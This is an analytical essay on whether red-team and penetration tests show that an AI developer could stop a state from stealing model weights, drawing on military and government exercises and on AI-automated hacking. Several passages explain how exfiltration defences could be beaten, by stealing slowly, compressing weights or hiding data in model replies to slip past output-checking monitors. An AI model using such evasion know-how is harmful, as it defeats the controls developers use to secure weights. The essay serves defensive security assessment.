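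| Daily use by staff and servers | No | No | Only if still in service | No | Yes |
| Monitoring | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, until the file leaves |
| Encryption in use | No | Only if servers load it | Only if still in service | Only with the same chips | Yes |

Encryption in use protects the weights while the model is running. A developer can encrypt a stored file, but chips normally need the decrypted weights to run the model, so a thief may try to read them from the chips' memory instead. No server loads a marker file, so testers trying to steal one have no reason to attack that memory.

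Clients can easily overlook how many copies of the weights exist. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights presumably sit in several separately run environments. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest report, reports Anthropic's concern that new computing capacity keeps arriving at providers whose security varies.

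Suppose a developer keeps copies of the weights in eight places and puts the flag in one. Suppose also that in half of vulnerable companies the weakness exposes all eight copies, and in the other half it exposes only one, with each copy equally likely. The weakness then exposes the flag 56% of the time (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8). That would cut c, the chance that the test covers the state's route, from the coverage table's 0.42 to 0.24. With d still at 0.5, a clean test would raise the board member's estimate from 10% to 11.2%, rather than to 12.3%. The client can avoid this loss by putting all eight places in scope and counting proof of access to any copy as success.

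### How long two terabytes take to leave

The size of model weights gives defenders an unusual advantage. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that other secrets, such as emails and source code, are much smaller. A strict enough limit on uploads might stop an attacker from stealing the weights even if they had completely taken over the servers that run the model. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

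Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". A 2-terabyte model, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 44 hours to copy out at 100 megabits per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. A one-kilobyte marker file would take less than a hundredth of a second even at the slower speed.

A marker test therefore cannot test a limit on outgoing data. If the testers capture the marker, the company can fairly object that the limit might have stopped them from taking the real weights. If they fail to capture it, something other than the limit must have stopped them.

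A full-size dummy can also mislead the client, because a slow theft may not finish before the test ends. At 1 megabit per second, a team that copied for all twelve weeks of a test would move only 0.9 terabytes. The client would record a clean result even if nobody had noticed the theft and it would have succeeded a few months later. The client could instead count the theft as a success if the team moved 20 gigabytes unnoticed, which takes about 44 hours at that speed, and then calculate how long the rest would take. That would be a better rule, but the client still wouldn't know whether its defenders would catch the thief during those months.

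It also matters whether the limit applies to each server or to the whole data centre. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and makes each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. At 1 megabit per second each, the servers could together send 2 terabytes in 27 minutes. Testers with a foothold on only one server would find that the limit worked and miss this weakness.

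### Anthropic's limits and a patient thief

In 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. Its security systems can also block unusual traffic. Anthropic expects the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's systems. In its February 2026 report, the company said the limits make large thefts slower and easier to detect.

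None of these descriptions includes a speed, so an outsider can't do the calculation for Anthropic. The August 2026 report lists the same ten main controls, including the limits. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them, and the public version doesn't show which six.

Anthropic doesn't claim that these controls would stop a state. Its ASL-3 protections don't cover state programmes that specifically target the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no frontier AI developer, including Anthropic, can yet protect its weights against such attackers.

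A patient attacker can get around a seemingly strict limit on transfer speed by taking longer. A thief who stayed hidden for 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM intrusions, could move 2 terabytes at less than half a megabit per second.

The thief can also shrink the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. They report that weights could be compressed 16 to 100 times this way.

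| Speed of outgoing data | 2 terabytes | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 5.1 years | 116 days |

Compression also reduces a thief's risk of getting caught. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1%, a thief has a 16% chance of going undetected for 185 days but an 89% chance of going undetected for 11.6 days.

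These results may not carry over to the largest models. The main experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test after 16-fold compression and retraining. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the only evidence was that the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals. A thief would also have to compress the model inside the data centre, where somebody might notice the extra work. Still, a developer that sets its limit by the uncompressed size could be off by a factor of ten or more. Testers using a dummy full of random numbers would miss this mistake, because they could not check whether a compressed copy still worked.

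The limit also has to be high enough to let replies to customers through. A commenter on the forum post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a limit alone might delay a thief by only a day. Another commenter replied that somebody would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. A careful thief would therefore hide a little data in each ordinary reply.

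Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch this by rerunning the model with the same random settings and checking whether it would have produced the same words. In their tests on a model of 30 billion parameters, this cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about a day. They also argue that a model stolen very slowly may no longer be worth having. That loss of value would matter more to a commercial rival than to a state seeking a dangerous ability the old model already had.

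Very slow leaks can still get past such checks. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), some attacks that hid a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of one) escaped detection over 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2 terabytes would take about 530 trillion tokens. Producing that many would take nearly six years at the forum's estimate of OpenAI's output, assuming a terabyte of text contains 250 billion tokens. Leaking a 32-byte encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen ordinary replies. A marker file is therefore a fair stand-in for a key, though not for the weights.

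### What a single flag leaves out

A test in which attackers try to capture the model weights, or a stand-in for them, is an appropriate way to test the claim that nobody could steal the weights. A board may interpret the result more broadly, as meaning that a state would steal nothing at all.

A state might want the training methods instead of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Employees know some of these methods from memory, but others are recorded in code and documents. With transfers limited to 1 megabit per second, a 100-kilobyte design document could be copied out in less than a second.

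A state might also want to change the weights. Anthropic has warned that very sophisticated attackers may try to modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. Limiting outgoing data does little to prevent this, because the harmful change travels inwards. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had built a prototype that checks whether a running model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Testers could try to alter a harmless dummy model on its way to the servers and see whether a check like this detects the change.

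Lasting access is valuable too, as Volt Typhoon's operations show, and even temporary use of a model can be. In 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, so a test whose flag was the weights would have counted the intrusion as a failed attack.

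A test team might read the training code in week three, gain the ability to change model files in week six, and still have undetected access in week twelve, yet be unable to take the dummy weights because of a limit on outgoing data. If taking those weights is the only flag, the client records a pass, though an intelligence service with the same access would probably consider the operation a success.

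The client can set a separate flag for each goal, but the same testers then have less time for each one. It takes less work to keep one flag and have the testers log everything else they could have read, changed or kept using along the way.

### What developers have published

There seems to be very little public evidence about how weight security performs in tests. No test with a stated target, rules and result turned up in general web searches on weight theft and red teaming, a search of research preprints, or Anthropic's reports and roadmap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the testing company Irregular's page about its work with RAND, does not describe one either. The search did not cover the websites of OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, so one of those companies may have published such a test.

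Anthropic's 2025 report says that the company used red-team exercises to find oversights in its controls, and that outside testers look for weaknesses that could expose the weights. It doesn't say what the testers had to capture, what they could do or how far they got.

Anthropic has published much more about a different kind of red-teaming. In October 2026 it announced that it had completed a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming", which concerned the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. An automated system attacked three generations of filters using eight questions and matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. The test had a clear target and result, but it provides no evidence about whether anyone could steal the weights.

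A developer has good reason to keep the details of a test of weight security secret, since they could help a thief. It could still publish the type of stand-in, its size and whether the testers had to get it out of the data centre. The closest public measurements come from studies such as Rinberg and colleagues', which used models whose weights anyone can download. They assume that the attacker already controls a server, so their results cover the last layer of defence but not the earlier ones.

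## Government and military exercises with misleading results

Governments have published much more about their test attacks than AI developers have, often because an auditor or a freedom-of-information request forced them to. Some of these exercises overstated the defenders' strength, and a few details overstated the attackers' strength. Because the records came out later, outsiders can work out which rules caused the errors.

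### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 a small NSA team attacked the US military's computer networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. According to Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018), the team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba who wanted to force a change in American policy. The team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools anyone could find on the internet. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* adds that the rules banned secret zero-days.

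According to SC Magazine's summary of a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, the team used those tools to break into the Defense Department's whole network in four days. On the first day it entered the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's command post for crises. Many systems required no login or had very simple passwords. According to Security Magazine, the team had full control of more than 35 government networks. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said later that it had done only about 30% of what it could have.

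Martelle credits the team with showing that it could compromise civilian infrastructure, but the exercise papers list the attacks on power systems among the scenario's invented events. The exercise is therefore much better evidence about the military networks, which the team actually entered, than about the power grid.

Officials took the result seriously. One senior defence official called the exercise "the most interesting, informative, and challenging exercise" in a long time, according to the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)*. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders without the NSA's expertise got into military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the attack to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. According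 to slides released by the Department of Defense, this episode, codenamed Solar Sunrise, confirmed the exercise's findings. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint command for defending its networks.

The limit on tools led the exercise to understate the danger but did not invalidate its conclusion, because an attacker with better tools could have done at least as much. If the team had failed, the same limit would have made its failure nearly useless as evidence that a state would also fail.

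### Millennium Challenge 2002

The attackers' early success counted for much less in Millennium Challenge 2002. The exercise combined live and simulated troops and involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) puts the cost at $250 million. Joint Forces Command wanted to assess a new way of fighting that relied on better information and fast, coordinated strikes. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the enemy, a fictional force on the Persian Gulf.

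Early in the game, Van Riper decided to strike first at a fleet of 16 American ships, according to the security website OODA Loop. According to Van Riper's own account in the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience studied the simulated hits and judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that they had worked backwards from the number of ships the American side needed to continue.

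A fault in the simulation also helped the attackers by preventing the American ships' missiles from shooting down missiles fired from aircraft. But the fault did not explain the defeat, because the fleet lost only one ship fewer when the naval officer removed every hit from an air-launched missile.

After most of the fleet was restored, the enemy faced tightening restrictions. The controllers had already forbidden it to start major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because they didn't have enough staff to run the game around the clock. A later rule let American ground forces, but not the enemy's, start combat at night. The exercise director refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, although the plan for defending the mainland relied on them. The American side fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had in 2007, the year in which the scenario was set.

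On 29 July the director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Controllers told enemy air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb the expected strikes. They scripted the surrender of two islands so that the American side had to attack only two others. When American surveillance could not find the enemy commander, controllers scripted the commander's location each day until a "preplanned demise" on 9 August.

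The organisers had a practical defence. Thousands of live troops were waiting for their part of the exercise, and one controller wrote that staff were adjusting the simulated forces because a live event had to go ahead. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that troops who "died" on the first day would learn nothing by sitting idle for the next thirteen days. Pace was right about training, and sending everyone home after one simulated battle would have been a poor use of $250 million.

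But that defence doesn't turn the eventual American victory into evidence that the new way of fighting worked. Once the controllers had decided that the American side would win, its victory was equally likely with a good plan or a bad one, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. Van Riper made nearly the same point when he wrote that the game could be presented only as a training exercise.

Van Riper was not neutral, and he did not see the American side's information during the game. But Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own review that the controllers had constrained the enemy so that the American side would win, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*. The National Security Archive reports that the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for Van Riper's report, and then released only part of it.

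The controllers could have met both needs by recording the fleet's defeat as the result of the first battle, then putting the ships back and letting Van Riper fight a second one freely. A company can do the same when defenders catch its red team early, by recording the detection before giving the testers another foothold.

### Advance knowledge at Y-12

Defenders can also get an unfair advantage without the controllers' approval. The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons, and its guards practise against mock attackers. In a June 2003 test, they won all four battles. Computer simulations had predicted they would lose two, which made a federal manager at the site suspicious.

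The Department of Energy's inspector general reported in January 2004 that two guards had seen the simulations of all four attacks shortly before the test, and concluded that the results were unreliable. Current and former guards also described cheating that went back to the 1980s. Some said they had learned in advance which building the attackers would target, and others described tampering with the laser equipment that registered hits.

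On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the site's fences and reached the outer wall of the uranium storehouse. They painted slogans, splashed blood and hammered on the wall. The inspector general found that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months and that guards were used to frequent false alarms. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

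The break-in exposed a weakness that a mock battle could easily miss. The mock battle tested whether guards could defeat attackers they knew were coming, but the activists reached the wall because nobody responded properly to the signs that they were there. The break-in does not prove that the guards would have lost an honest test nine years earlier, since staff and equipment had changed and the activists wanted to protest, not steal uranium.

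The problem of advance knowledge continued after the break-in. About a month later, a federal inspector found a copy of a written security test, with the answers, in a guard's patrol vehicle before the guards had taken the test.

### The 2018 audit of weapon systems

Testers often beat the computer defences of American weapons despite working under severe limits. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, reviewed tests of weapons under development from 2012 to 2017 and found that testers had routinely discovered serious flaws in nearly all of them. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third team made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

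In one test, an intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers' activity, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. In another, the team rebooted a system to imitate an attack that briefly disabled it. The operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing.

The developers of one system had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the new testers used the same weaknesses to take control.

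GAO warned that even these bad results understated the danger. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had just 41 hours. The average BRICKSTORM intruder stayed about 230 times longer than that team had. Testers on one project could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon used it. Other testers could not attack through classified networks or had to imitate outside connections in a laboratory. The tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts and mostly imitated attackers with basic to moderate skills.

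Testers had so little time that they looked for the easiest way in and left other weaknesses undiscovered. A weapons programme could fix every flaw listed in its test report and still have most of its flaws, including some that the testers would have found with another week.

One system kept out remote attackers but failed against insiders and people who could get physically close without authorisation. An accurate report on the remote attacks alone would have looked reassuring.

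Some programme officials complained that the tests exaggerated the danger because the testers received design details and access that an enemy would not have. Test organisations and NSA officials replied that an enemy would have more time and money than the testers, and that the extra help made the tests more like attacks by capable enemies. As with leg-ups in bank tests, this reply is valid only for help that a state could have obtained itself.

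Other officials told GAO that their systems were secure, though they had never tested them. They cited the security controls they had installed, but testers had repeatedly defeated badly configured controls.

### What the Pentagon says about its red teams

DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, has warned for years that its red teams fall short of the states they imitate. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reports that in fiscal year 2018 the teams found it harder to break into military networks than before. But DOT&E estimated that the defences were not improving faster than the attackers. Anyone who looked only at the red teams' difficulties could have concluded that the military was becoming safer.

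A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described a "widening gap" between the red teams and state attackers, and warned that unrepresentative tests could give commanders a "false sense of confidence". In fiscal year 2022, DOT&E said shortages of people and resources still limited the Pentagon's ability to test itself against simulated state attackers. DefenseScoop's *Rapid loss of talent contributing to DOD cyber shortfalls* linked the wider problem to staff leaving for private industry.

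*Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's most recent annual report, published in March 2026, calls for more trained red teams and says the existing ones must be fully staffed. It also says test teams need more expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols, radio links and AI-based attacks to improve defences against advanced states. This is milder than the 2019 warning, but it still describes teams that lack some of the skills they need. A test of an AI developer would also depend on one of those skills, attacking cloud systems.

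DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated six of the 12 systems assessed that fiscal year as survivable, meaning able to withstand the threats they were likely to face. This is an apparent improvement on the previous nine years, when 40 of 132 systems (30%) were rated survivable. The ratings cover both physical and digital threats, but DOT&E said that cyber weaknesses were the main reason systems fell short.

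The improvement could easily be chance. If the true rate were still 30%, at least six of 12 systems would pass about one year in eight. Cyber testers were also not allowed to test some networks and subsystems. A higher pass rate could mean better systems, easier tests or luck, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

### SILENTSHIELD

CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercises avoid several of these problems. The infrastructure operator described earlier had asked for its test, but federal law lets CISA probe civilian agencies without their permission. CISA's 2023 test of a large agency lasted about eight months. The team spent the first five imitating state hackers without the knowledge of the agency's network defenders, then spent the other three working with the defenders to improve their monitoring.

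The team got in through a known, unpatched flaw in a web server. It took over the surrounding group of machines but had no login for the agency's main Windows network. If the test had ended there, the agency could have reported that its main network had withstood the attack.

Meanwhile, the team was sending phishing emails, and one employee opened a malicious file. The team used that employee's computer to find a list of administrators' passwords that a former employee had left in a shared folder. The passwords for two of the accounts had not changed in more than eight years. The team eventually controlled the entire Windows network and reached some of the agency's most sensitive systems. CISA thought a real attacker could probably also have crossed into the Windows network from the first group of machines, either by spending longer guessing passwords or by getting stolen ones elsewhere.

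The defenders missed some conspicuous activity. A fault in one of the team's programs sent eight gigabytes of data through the network in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. After reaching its main goals, the team began to imitate less skilled attackers so that somebody would notice, but nobody did during the first phase.

The testers even moved from the agency into a partner organisation. A password they cracked at one partner did not let them into its other machines, but it helped them crack the password of a more powerful account at a second partner and enter a machine there. CISA noted that ordinary tests rarely examine these routes between organisations because of legal agreements and disputes over who owns the networks, although advanced attackers value them.

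SILENTSHIELD still had rules that a spy would not follow. As in its test of the infrastructure operator, the team told a few insiders about the vulnerability it had used. This warning could have helped the defenders a great deal, but they didn't use it. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly.

### Errors in both directions

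The errors in these exercises came from conditions that made the defenders look stronger than they were, or from artificial help that did the same for the attackers. This section treats the American side in Millennium Challenge as the defenders because the exercise was testing its methods.

| Exercise | Conditions that flattered the defenders | Help that flattered the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver 97 | Public tools only | Invented attacks on power systems |
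| Millennium Challenge 2002 | Restored ships; limits on the enemy; scripted victories | A fault in the simulated American missiles |
| Y-12 test, 2003 | Two guards saw the attack plans | None known |
| Weapon tests, 2012 to 2017 | Short tests; excluded networks; basic tools | Design details and access, if a state could not have got them |
| SILENTSHIELD, 2023 | A warning about the unpatched server | None known |

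If the defenders won an exercise, a reader should look for conditions that made them look better than they were, such as the leak at Y-12. If the attackers won, the reader should look for help that a real attacker would not have had.

An exercise's results are usually easier to correct when the exercise helped the attackers than when it restricted them. In Millennium Challenge, the naval officer could remove the doubtful hits and recount the ships because the simulation had recorded each hit. It had no record of the attacks that Van Riper never got to make, so nobody could correct the results for those.

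### Lessons for an AI developer

A private developer shouldn't assume that the success rates from these exercises apply to it. Many of the weapons in GAO's audit began development before the Pentagon paid much attention to their cybersecurity, and the networks of 1997 were far weaker than modern ones. A good AI developer has presumably removed its default passwords, so the hour testers once took to enter a weapon system is a poor guide to how long the developer's defences would last.

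The problem of advance knowledge does carry over. Suppose the developer buys the test from the earlier example, in which c and d are both 0.9 and a clean result raises the board member's estimate from 10% to 37%. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that somebody leaked the plan to the defenders, and that testers always fail against forewarned defenders. The chance of exposing a vulnerable company falls from 81% to 65%, and a clean result raises the estimate only to 24%, about half the original increase. The board should therefore know who had the plan, and the people whose work is being tested should not have had it.

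A developer could face pressure similar to that which changed Millennium Challenge, but from customers who need its models and staff with deadlines rather than troops waiting to train. If a test starts to disrupt their work, managers may reasonably want to move it to less busy systems or tell the defenders to stand down. If they do, the report should give the results from before and after the change separately. Someone who is not responsible for the defences should approve the change, because a security chief who can change the rules during a test could use that power to avoid losing.

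A developer does not have SILENTSHIELD's legal powers. Its board can order a test without telling the security staff, but cannot authorise an attack on a cloud provider or a supplier. The developer can still reproduce the exercise's two phases, first measuring how long the testers go unnoticed and only then letting them teach the defenders. It should also retest old flaws, since one weapons programme fixed only one in 20.

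The Pentagon's shortage of skilled testers gives a developer some reason to doubt its own testers. The Pentagon can draw on classified intelligence about foreign attackers, yet its testing office has still found its teams' imitations of them inadequate. A testing firm might employ some of the people who left the Pentagon, and could be better than a military team at attacking cloud systems. But if it promises to imitate a top state, it should be able to explain how it can do so more accurately than the Pentagon's teams. Any government team that did the testing, as some proposals suggest, might face the same shortage of skilled people.

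The manager at Y-12 became suspicious because he had a prediction to compare with the result. A developer can easily get the same protection by asking its engineers and testers, before the test, how far they expect the attack to get. If they expect the testers to get past the outer defences and the testers never do, the defences may be better than expected. But before accepting that explanation, the board should check whether information leaked, the rules changed late or the defenders were unusually alert that week.

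## Whether AI-automated penetration testing narrows the gap

Skilled testers are scarce even at the Pentagon, but a company can run as many copies of an AI model as it can pay for. AI models became much better at breaking into computers during 2026, so a board might ask whether a test by hundreds of them would be good evidence that the company could withstand a state's attack. Such a test would greatly reduce some of the differences between testers and states but hardly change others.

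### How a testing agent works

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write. In a penetration test, the tools are mostly the command-line programs that human testers use. The operator gives the agent a goal and a list of permitted targets. The agent writes a plan, then probes the network to see which machines respond and what software they run. It picks an apparent weakness, tries to exploit it, checks whether the attempt worked, and uses the result to choose its next step. It may repeat this loop thousands of times.

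A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so a long test has to be organised. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes a system called ARTEMIS that divides the work. A supervising model keeps notes and a task list. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor starts another copy to investigate it in the background, with instructions written for that job. A separate step tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. When a session gets too long, the system summarises its progress, clears the rest and carries on.

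ARTEMIS had up to eight helpers working at once, and about three on average. A person can't work in parallel this way. One of the professionals in the same study noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

### Ten professionals and a university network

Lin and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with ten security professionals on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 for up to ten hours of work, and the comparison used only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run. All participants started with a student's level of access and earned points based on how difficult and serious their findings were.

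The better of two versions of ARTEMIS scored 95.2, behind the best human at 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. Nine of the 11 flaws it reported were real. One kind of false alarm came from misreading a web server's reply and mistaking a failed login for a successful one. ARTEMIS also struggled with anything that needed a mouse and a screen, and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten people found. But it broke into an old server that the humans had given up on because their browsers refused to load the page.

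The version of ARTEMIS that came second in the study cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The study's most quotable figure, $18 an hour, is for the weaker version. That version beat only five of the ten people, and barely half of its reports were valid.

The human results are just as useful for estimating d, the chance that testers find a route within the scope. All ten people found at least one critical flaw, so even a mediocre tester would have found one on this network. But together they found 49 different flaws, most of which appeared in only one or two people's reports. Nobody found more than 13, so a tester can find many flaws and still miss most of them.

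The study was a search for flaws, not an imitation of a spy. The university's IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The rules prohibited attacking suppliers or cloud providers and sending deceptive emails, much as an ordinary penetration-testing contract would.

### A network built to resist

The models in that study are now old. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests newer ones on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges and published results for the hardest on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

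The Zero Energy range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find. The network had separate Windows systems for the office, administration and research. An agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and was told to obtain the scrambled password of the research system's main administrator, with no advice about how to do it.

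| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

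The earlier method for interpreting a run of clean tests also applies to a run of successful attacks. Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate below about 78%. That bound applies to GPT-6.2 Astra on this network, under conditions that favored the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The models ran without their usual safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had switched off one of Windows' stronger password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach the inner servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

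Some other simplifications may have made the attack harder. The network was small and had no real users, forgotten accounts or links to cloud services, which can all give an attacker a way in.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as the 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A spy needs to both break in and stay hidden, and the models had improved much faster at breaking in.

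### Two claims about real networks

Simulations leave some doubt about how agents would do against a real organisation. Two much-discussed claims from 2026 lack the details a careful reader would want before accepting that they settle the question.

At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him Mythos needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of AI models before release. According to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, social media users then dropped the context and spread the remark as news of a hostile break-in.

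Warner's account of the test was second-hand. Ten days later, no government agency had publicly confirmed it, and nobody had disclosed which systems were involved, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. In KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an anonymous official told the Associated Press that the model identified vulnerabilities during a joint exercise by Anthropic and American intelligence agencies. This is a milder claim, since finding a vulnerability is much less than breaking into a system.

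Even if Warner's version is right, it mostly concerns what a model can do once it is inside a network. The most secret networks generally have no connection to the internet, so somebody presumably gave Mythos initial access. A foreign state would need an insider, a tampered delivery or some other way to get that access. The exercise would then be a frightening result about the inner defences, but it wouldn't show whether the outer ones work.

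The second claim came from Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Its AI agents attacked Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report on a draft of Cathedral's findings. The agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages, through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

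Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the intruders had not touched customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools and so gains from an alarming result, replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the *Post*, thought that they were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

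According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days attacking the company's own software and failed. The agents later succeeded because they tried a different route, not because they had become more skilled. If the rules had excluded outside suppliers' products, as many contracts do, the test would have ended with a clean result after the first failure.

### What agents change and what they leave alone

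The gap in labour is the easiest to close. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. The small six-week contract might cost $230,000, which at that rate would buy about 530 forty-hour weeks of work instead of 24. At the same rate, the 104,000 person-weeks of an OC5 operation would cost about $45 million, which a large AI developer could afford.

An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things, so running 500 copies does not amount to 500 independent searches. The scattered findings at the university suggest using several different models and keeping some people on the team.

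Agents can also keep testing after a human team would have moved on to its next client. In the earlier example of an administrator who occasionally leaves a copy of the weights exposed, a six-week test has a 6% chance of overlapping with the mistake, but agents that check every day for a year have a 39% chance.

AI is also changing the supply of unknown flaws. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Mozilla had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. If an agent finds a zero-day for a few hundred dollars, testers can afford to use that flaw on a client, report it and look for another.

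Automation makes testing labour cheaper, but it doesn't remove the obstacles that make testers leave out some methods, which are law, consent and the need for physical presence or years of preparation. An engineer's private life is still off limits to an AI agent. A model can write a persuasive message to an employee with debts, but the contract still forbids the bribe. It can't carry a device past a guard or open a crate of servers on its way to a data centre. An agent deployed in 2026 also can't have spent the previous two years befriending the maintainer of an open-source program.

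Agents can look for some of the traces that such operations leave. For example, they can compare every program's packaged release with its public code, which would have exposed the script behind the XZ back door. This work is tedious, so it suits a machine. But an agent that examines a server through its software would miss an altered chip, just as a human tester would.

### A higher d under the same ceiling

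Most of these improvements raise d in the formula for a clean result but hardly affect c, the chance that the state's route is in scope. The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − c), however good the testers are.

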